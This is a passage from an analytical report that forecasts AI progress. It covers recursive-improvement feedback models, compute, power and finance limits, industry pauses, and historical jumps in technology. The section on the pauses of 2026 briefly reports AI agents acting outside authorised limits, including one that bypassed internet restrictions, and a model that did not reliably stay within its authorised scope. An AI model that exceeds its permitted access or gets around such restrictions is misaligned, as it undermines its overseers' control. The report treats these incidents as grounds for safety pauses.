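Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how quickly the doubling times shorten depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is again 2, but the doubling times shorten as slowly as in the second row.

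In practice, no series of doublings would reach its end. In the first row, the tenth doubling would take eight days and the twentieth six hours, while training a large model from scratch takes weeks or months. There are also limits to how much algorithms can improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses chips at 50% of their capacity, which can be improved at most twofold. And if two steps of training each use half the compute and AI makes one of them need almost no compute, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. With limits like these, there could be a growth spurt that ends once AI has improved what it can. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's agents to robots that help pick apples but reach only the low-hanging ones.

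In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect friction to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity, as usually happens in nature. They add that nobody knows when this would happen for AI research. The timing matters more than whether growth could be infinite, because even ten doublings would be a thousandfold gain.

The DeepMind report also gives a baseline for progress without such a loop. Each year, hardware performance per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware about 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times, so "effective compute" grows roughly tenfold. Whether ability then grows linearly or exponentially depends on how it responds to compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 ECI points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Tenfold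 growth should then add 15 points a year, which is the rate Epoch AI measured after April 2024. Linear growth on the ECI therefore already requires exponential growth in inputs, and accelerating growth would require inputs to grow faster than exponentially.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, which found that research productivity was falling in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Doubling chip density at the same regular pace took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

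Ideas can get steadily harder to find and still come fast enough to sustain an intelligence explosion, if the product of the research can also do the research. Chip density doubled about 20 times over those four decades, while research effort doubled only about four times, which makes r about 5 for chips. But chips could not design their successors, so people had to supply the extra effort.

For AI software, r is closer to 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that research effort triples annually, because staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. The table applies that assumption to the efficiency estimates they collected.

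| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, a 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All of model development, a 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All of model development, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

These values imply anything from a loop that dies out to an explosion within two years. The figure for effort is also uncertain. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort now grows much faster than threefold a year, and software progress has not sped up to match, r is lower than the table suggests.

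Other researchers have also come out near the borderline. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI examined several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu summarise the Epoch result as possibly high enough for an explosion, on imperfect and mixed evidence. Eth and Davidson were more confident in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). They argued that the loop could overcome diminishing returns without additional chips, and saw possible ways around slow training runs and expensive experiments.

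All these estimates describe years in which people did nearly all the research. A million copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than a million people would, which would lower λ. But they might also share results instantly and waste less effort. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July report for Epoch AI in which the economist Phil Trammell argues that limits on working in parallel could delay an explosion even after AI does all the research.

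### Whether research needs frontier-scale experiments

Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and on fixed hardware the compute for those tests doesn't grow with the number of AI researchers. The basic model leaves out this constraint because it treats research as only thinking.

Whitfill and Wu studied how far thinking can replace experiments, using a standard measure called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is high, better ideas and more careful experimental design can make up for scarce compute. If it is low, research needs both thinking and experiments, so additional researchers wait for results. The table restates their conditions in terms of r.

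| σ | What it means | Condition for accelerating progress on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Labour can easily replace compute | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Labour can partly replace compute | r above 1.8, if labour has a weight of 0.55 |
| Below 1 | Labour is a poor replacement | Ideas have to get easier to find as software improves |

Greenblatt's formula assumes the case in the middle row. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of 0.7 for technology in general, because wages make up about 70% of American research spending. That lowers the threshold for r to 1.4. In the bottom row, an explosion is almost impossible. For example, if σ were 0.5 and labour and compute had equal weight, an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double effective research effort.

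Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought much more compute per employee, as they should if compute can easily replace people. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which is high enough to make an explosion plausible.

They then repeated the analysis, assuming that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models. Training runs grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. Companies kept paying for them, as one would expect if nothing else could replace them. This time the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more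 experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. A constant error in the assumed ratio would cancel out, because the method relies on changes over time. But if the ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

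Developers already save compute by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this doesn't ease the compute limit if the method stays as good as it is now. It would help if AI researchers got steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, and whether they do may be the most useful thing to measure.

Training compute could be a separate limit. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, report that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would help only developers with enough compute to use them, and progress on fixed hardware would eventually stop. However, researchers may have found algorithms suited to ever larger training runs because their employers planned such runs. With fixed hardware, they would probably have looked for different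 algorithms.

People can be the scarce input too, as long as AI can't do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this stage by separating two effects of better software, which lets each chip do more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. As in Amdahl's law, the tasks left to people soon limit the overall speed of research, so a feedback loop might stay weak for years and strengthen abruptly near full automation. The model leaves out limits on training and experiments, which could still hold the loop back.

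### The loop's strength in September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop was before full automation. Their condition comes down to a single number:

k = r × (proportional rise in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5

The loop sustains itself if k is above 1. For this to happen, assuming r is 1, each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

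They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview, which works out to 9% for each of the 16 points. That makes k a little under 0.6. Naam's more pessimistic view, that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, implies a k between 0.1 and 0.2.

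The 9% figure is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate the benefit and labour is only one part of research effort. By Greenblatt's formula, four times as much labour raises effort about 2.1 times, which is 5% per point rather than 9%. But the 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If r is 2.1, the highest value implied by the efficiency estimates, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a 9% gain would exceed it. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

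According to the paper, the gain per point should increase as models improve. Polls at Anthropic don't show this yet. Staff estimates doubled from about 6 times to 12 within a few months in 2026. At 29 points a year, models improve by 7 to 10 points in three or four months, so the gain was again 7% to 10% per point. The polls are weak evidence, but the twelvefold figure fits the September estimate quite well, so it isn't proof of an explosion.

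A loop with k below 1 can still speed up progress a great deal. If staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates, the model implies that progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − k) times its old pace. That is twice the old pace at k = 0.5, between two and two and a half times with k a little under 0.6, and ten times at k = 0.9. The doubled pace METR measured at Anthropic is therefore about what a loop too weak to explode would produce.

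### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR published its report on Anthropic, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She had not worked on the report or seen its redacted parts.

Cotra starts from the doubled pace and works out how much AI must be helping. Progress comes from hardware as well as software, so if AI speeds up only software, the pace of software progress has to more than double. If each had supplied half of past progress, for instance, software would now have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so she squares the range to get the necessary gain in labour, four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help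 to keep up the new pace. She settles on roughly tenfold and notes that the staff polls gave a similar figure.

The first step is sound. At 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, gaining 29 points a year requires effective compute to grow almost 90-fold annually. Hardware accounts for nearly a fourfold gain, which leaves about 23-fold for software. Software usually improves threefold a year, so this would take close to three times as many doublings. The tenfold estimate is weaker because it assumes that AI caused nearly all of the acceleration. If extra compute for experiments caused much of it, as Tadepalli argues, AI helped researchers less than the estimate implies.

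Cotra then expects better models to speed up research further, which would produce better models sooner. A simpler calculation than hers gives a similar date. Suppose Anthropic's pace rose from 15 to 29 points a year while its models gained 22 points, and that it doubles again with every further 22 points. The next 22 points would take under seven months and the 22 after that just over three. Each later gain of 22 points would take half as long as the one before, so all of them together would take 13 months.

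| How the pace changes | ECI points gained in the next 12 months |
|---|---|
| Doubles with every 22 points | 78 |
| Doubles with every 44 points | 39 |
| Stays at 29 points a year | 29 |

Nobody knows what score would count as superintelligence, but a gain of 78 points in a year would be nearly four times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, while a gain of 39 would be fast progress of a familiar kind. Mowshowitz, who takes the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 very seriously, likewise warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in acceleration can greatly shift the dates.

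Cotra and the September paper reach different conclusions, but both are consistent with AI having roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. They disagree about whether the next improvement will speed up research by a larger factor than the last one did. The paper's estimate assumes a constant gain per point, and with k below 1 the pace levels off. For progress to compound as Cotra describes, the feedback loop must already be strong enough or become so within months. A single doubling is not enough evidence to tell which is right, because both a weak loop and the first stage of an explosion would produce one.

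Her extrapolation also assumes that bottlenecks won't slow progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, but the company redacted the analysis. If AI did cause the doubling, experiments cannot have been a strict limit up to now, since progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. But experiments could still become a limit at five times the old pace, even if they weren't one at twice that pace.

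Even explosive AI progress can look slow for most of its duration. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month transition from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research becomes ten times as productive over the transition. The first half of the gain in capability takes about 15 months and the second half only three. Gan presents these inputs as a scenario rather than estimates from data, but any model in which most of the speed comes at the end would produce a similar pattern.

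Finally, Cotra's extrapolation treats capability as one quantity, so AI that gets better at AI research also gets better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrower acceleration is more likely in the near term. The loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, and software can test many of those automatically. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI can write endless mathematics and programming problems and keep those with verified answers, but in other fields it will probably have to learn much more from each example. Research on algorithms might find a way to do that, and a narrow acceleration could then quickly become a broad one.

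## Limits on computing power, money and data, and deliberate pauses

Much of AI companies' progress has come from using several times more chips, electricity and money each year. This growth cannot continue for long, because the companies would soon need more than the whole economy can supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts this year's capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, at nearly $700 billion. If that spending tripled every year, it would pass $50 trillion in four years, about half of what the world now produces annually.

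Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. So far OpenAI and Anthropic have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they can't, fourfold growth would require spending about three times as much each year as the year before.

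| Yearly growth in spending | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | Year 4 as a share of today's world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, the recent pace | $1.2 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $5.8 trillion | 5% |
| 100% | $1.4 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $5.6 trillion | $11 trillion | 10% |
| 200%, for fourfold growth in compute | $2.1 trillion | $6.3 trillion | $19 trillion | $57 trillion | 50% |

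Better algorithms could partly make up for slower growth in compute. Suppose that growth fell from 3.75-fold a year, the rate in Google DeepMind's baseline, to 1.5-fold, which better chips alone could provide. If algorithms still became three times as efficient every year, the best ECI score would rise by about 10 points a year instead of 16. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, because researchers had less compute for experiments, the score would rise by about 5 points a year.

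### Chips and memory

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

World supply has recently grown more slowly than in that example. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If a dollar keeps buying the same amount of compute, world supply would be too small to sustain the two companies' growth rates beyond about 2030. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop then, because companies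 would keep adding chips, the chips would keep improving, and researchers can train new models on a fixed amount of compute.

Companies also need chips to run the models they have already trained, and these chips are currently in short supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. Memory is often the bottleneck. For every token it writes, a model must read its parameters and its record of the preceding text from memory, and agents work with very long texts. The newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce about 20 billion tokens a second from a large open model given 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million given 128,000.

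Engineers have eased this bottleneck. According to Epoch AI's November figures, capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. The growth in capacity was still less than half the estimated growth in demand, and the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% this year by May.

### Power and data for a single training run

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how large a training run each input to training would allow by 2030. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate the largest run in 2030 would be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI has since put the growth at about fivefold a year. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, was about 25 times the size of GPT-4's, so reaching the size projected for 2030 would take another 400-fold increase.

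| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across linked sites | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Chip production | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Delays between steps that must run in sequence | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips. A training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would need about 6 gigawatts, even with more efficient chips and longer training. OpenAI's data centres had a total of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would draw 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

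The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so the difficulty is getting several gigawatts to the right places in time. New gas or solar plants take three to five years from the decision to build, so companies have to order most of the power for 2030 by 2027. So far construction has nearly kept up. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it has more than tripled each year.

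The estimate for data is the least certain. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words. Images, audio and video might triple the usable supply, but nobody knows how much a model can learn from a video compared with a page of text. Text written by AI could add much more.

### Company finance

The 2024 study left open whether companies would want to pay for such runs. They now spend almost everything they earn on efforts to carry them out. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth in spending would then depend on borrowing or selling shares.

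Lenders have been willing to finance AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, announced when the company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. The chip designer Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the chip debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed part but required 8.5% on the unguaranteed part, which is also repaid last.

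Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This is reasonable for the next year or two, but the argument applies less to a downturn. Broadcom and Google both profit when Anthropic expands, and Google also guarantees rents at the data centres. If demand for AI fell, both companies would lose sales just as lenders called on their guarantees.

Memory and chips therefore already limit AI companies, mainly in how many agents they can run. Towards 2030, electricity is the most likely physical limit on a single training run. By then, money would be as serious a limit, unless AI had made the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers it feasible for the trends to continue until 2030, and lists a change in investors' mood and tight regulation among the most credible reasons they might not.

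### Whether the speed-up since 2024 was a one-off

Progress might also slow without any shortage, because the compute used for reinforcement learning can't grow faster than developers' total compute forever. When developers began training models to reason, reinforcement learning used so little compute that they could increase it much faster than the total. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) describes tenfold growth every few months.

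Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold every four months, while the total grows fourfold a year. After eight months, reinforcement learning makes up 40% of the total. From then on, it can hardly grow faster than the total, so its growth drops from a thousandfold a year to about fourfold. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that two years of this boost would leave time horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied. That would put progress two years ahead of the old trend, after which the old pace would return.

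In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord adds that reinforcement learning is an expensive way to improve a model. In charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, using 100 times more compute to answer questions raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second gain is about half as large, Ord concludes that matching the first would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Most further gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model, whereas a developer pays for training once.

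In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He predicted only a slight slowdown in 2026 because he thought reinforcement learning could still grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that high running costs don't last. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Scoring 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took about 43 million tokens in April 2025. That December it took 5 million, at about a third of the cost. At a 10-fold annual fall, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because it comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on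 the horizontal axis, and because newer training methods probably get more from the same compute.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of any given benchmark score falls remarkably fast, but also that much of the progress at the top came from models that cost more to run. Both sides can cite these findings. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that part of the rising cost is harmless, because a model uses more compute for a week's work than for an hour's, just as a person would cost more for a week than for an hour. The expense becomes a barrier only if it grows faster than the value of the work.

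Epoch AI's reply is convincing about the cost of existing abilities but weaker on new ones, because frontier companies always pay the high initial price. Evidence from 2026 doesn't favour the one-off argument either. Reinforcement learning should have caught up with the rest of training by now, yet METR's doubling time has not lengthened. OpenAI's better pretraining may have replaced reinforcement learning as a source of progress. Ord's main prediction is for 2027 and later, so it remains untested.

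### How much a compute slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the dependence on compute into dates. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Both compute and the horizon had grown at steady rates since 2019, which leads to a simple rule:

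future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double. Under OpenAI's own spending plans, compute growth slows from about 2028. By this rule, AI with a one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is longer, at seven years, because the 80% horizon starts out shorter and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

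To test the model, they compared smaller and larger versions of two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the method stays nearly the same and only the compute changes. Time horizons rose with compute at similar rates in both, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest versions.

The 2033 date is probably too late. The best models have horizons near 40 hours, so a working month of about 170 hours is about two doublings away. Even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, they would reach it in early 2028, when the slowdown would just be starting. The rule matters more for later milestones, such as a horizon a thousand times as long as today's. That is ten doublings away, which would take three years at 3.6 months each, or six years if compute grows half as fast.

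Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute for experiments, not the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption excludes a feedback loop in which AI systems doing research improve AI on fixed hardware. If such a loop became strong, the delays would be shorter or disappear.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also slow down by choice, and in 2026 two did after their agents acted outside authorised limits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week halt in August to the reinforcement learning used to prepare its latest models for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, along with external tests of hacking ability.

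OpenAI's next pause was broader. By 25 September, after another incident, it had stopped other training and testing of its most capable models and their use with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, but it set no date. Three days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

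Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists tests of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, dated 17 November, less than eight weeks after the September announcement. By then the ban on use with tools had ended, at least for that model. It is unclear whether OpenAI trained it mostly before or after the pause.

These pauses were too short to show up in the capability data. At OpenAI's rate of 16.4 ECI points a year, progress amounts to 0.6 points in two weeks and 2.5 in eight, while the uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro was almost 7 points wide. A two-week pause would shorten METR's time horizon by less than 10%. OpenAI's perplexity scores kept improving through GPT-6.2, and its researchers spent more on coding agents in October than in September. At Anthropic, METR found that the pace had doubled despite the paused environments.

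A pause also delays progress by less than its own length if companies keep installing chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds pauses to his model of an 18-month transition to AI that surpasses human scientists. In the model, a year's growth in compute doubles the pace of research. By his formulas, if companies paused for a year at the start, they would finish about 11 months after resuming, so the transition would end about five months late. Capability would stand still for a year and then rise unusually fast. The inputs are hypothetical, but the effect would occur in any model where chips accumulate during the pause and speed up research afterwards.

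### Proposals to slow the whole field

A company that pauses alone may fall behind, so Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale says the call to slow down "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

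An agreed limit needs a measurable quantity. A cap on compute would not cover gains in efficiency, which one METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, considers a very large part of the acceleration. OpenAI proposes perplexity instead, and Microsoft has already published a comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. The scores are comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer and test text. For other developers, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman suggests measuring prediction error per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text.

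A more serious weakness of using perplexity as a limit is that it doesn't capture gains from reasoning. A cap at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, so an effective agreement would also have to cover post-training.

When countries agree to pause, the problem is that one of them could cheat secretly. Gan examines a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. In his example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, but two years into a pause, when far more compute has been installed, it needs less than six months. Each side then has less time to respond to a violation, so inspections have to become more thorough and more expensive. With his illustrative numbers, both sides would still gain from cooperating until about month 19, or month 32 if inspections cost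 half as much.

### How far engineering projections reach

We can project when growth in computing will reach a physical limit more precisely than we can project the size of that limit. Epoch AI's range for power across linked sites spans a factor of 100, but compute that grows fourfold a year covers that range in three years and four months. The range for data spans a factor of more than 3,000, which the same growth would cover in less than six years. Power plants and chip factories also take years to build, so construction plans give some warning.

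Projections based on a scarce input cannot account for future methods that need less of it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* finds that o1 did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, at science and mathematics without much more training compute. A forecast of progress in 2024 based on compute alone would have missed that gain. However, reasoning models write far more tokens for each answer, which is one reason chips for running them are now scarce.

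## What earlier technologies show about sudden advances and slow adoption

Researchers cannot predict new methods from engineering projections, so they also look to past technologies for some idea of how often progress leaps ahead of its trend and how long people take to put an advance to use. People who expect upheaval from AI tend to cite the atomic bomb, while those who expect gradual change tend to cite the electric motor.

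### AI Impacts' study of jumps

The most thorough count of sudden advances is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last revised substantially in 2020. The researchers collected possible examples of abrupt progress from the public, online searches and their own knowledge. For each one, they looked for a relevant quantity with a recorded history, and they ended up with 38 trends, from building heights to syphilis deaths.

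They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In their example, a quantity that has been rising by 2 a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate, 95 more than the five years that passed, so the jump is 95 years. They called jumps of at least 100 years large, and called a jump robust if they judged that no plausible continuation of the old trend would have reached the new record.

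They found 88 jumps equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them large. Only 14 of the large jumps were robust, and ten events produced all 14.

| Event | Trend | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
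| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
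| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends she studied, or 32%. She concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

### Two of the largest jumps

Nuclear weapons were a large jump in explosive power however one draws the earlier trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives doubled in power twice, from roughly half the power of TNT per kilogram to at most twice its power. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram, which took another eleven doublings. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* still puts the jump at more than 3,000 years of progress at the earlier rate if one assumes that progress was linear,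 or if one ignores early gunpowder.

But AI Impacts found no clear gain in cost from early atomic bombs. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it replaced, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the first nine bombs. The comparison is rough because the conventional prices cover only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb. By 1950, according to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, atomic bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing. The cost of destroying a city therefore fell very quickly, but over several years.

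AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for small improvements. It also notes that a few years before the bomb, most physicists thought it impossible, so nobody was investing in it. Both points support Christiano's view that a large jump requires everyone to have missed something. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so an equally neglected opportunity is less likely, though one could still come from an idea that most researchers dismiss.

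The bomb's 7,000-year jump is also a poor analogy for an intelligence explosion. That jump, in energy per kilogram, came mainly from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that people who compare AI to nuclear technology usually have a different event in mind, the moment when a pile of uranium becomes large enough for a chain reaction. That moment resembles a research feedback loop becoming strong enough to sustain itself.

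Whether the transatlantic telegraph was a sudden advance depends on what is measured. Before 1858, the fastest message from New York to London took more than a week by ship. The first cable took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message and failed within weeks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* calculates a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, but for a message of 140 characters, a length chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". At the cable's speed, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the jump disappears for long documents. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) uses a measure that combines how much information a line could carry with how far, and finds no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015.

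Several of the ten jumps came from a new technology that had been improving steadily until it crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then it was about four times as fast as a ship. Anyone following aircraft range and speed could have predicted the jump. AI could cause similar jumps in a job once it can do the last essential task, and someone who knows what that task is should be able to predict them just as well.

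### Whether the study gives a base rate for AI

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites AI Impacts' findings as evidence that a large jump in AI is unlikely. It adds that overall progress combines advances on many subproblems, so a jump in one often has little effect on the total. A large enough change of method could invalidate this reasoning by creating a new set of subproblems.

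The base rate is hard to estimate. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its 32% as a loose upper bound. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, which would mean 1% over ten years and 5% over fifty. But many of those years were in slow centuries when nobody set a record. The rate per record was 1.4%. If AI developers set six records a year, that rate implies about an 8% chance of such a jump each year, 80 times the first estimate.

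The study's ten-year minimum is also too high for a field that moves as fast as AI. AI Impacts would not count a jump in the ECI equal to two years of progress, even though it would exceed the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The study is therefore weak evidence against jumps large enough to matter in AI.

Features of products, such as the size of a ship, also averaged more jumps of ten years or more per trend (4.6) than all other measures (0.7). The ECI, which combines many tests, is probably more like the other measures. Both AI trends in the study were smooth. The ratings of chess programs contained no ten-year jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend covered just two years, so the AlexNet result is weak evidence.

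Grace's most useful finding for AI may be that sharp changes in the rate of progress tend to coincide with jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one such change, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a model that lands well above the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview did, is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

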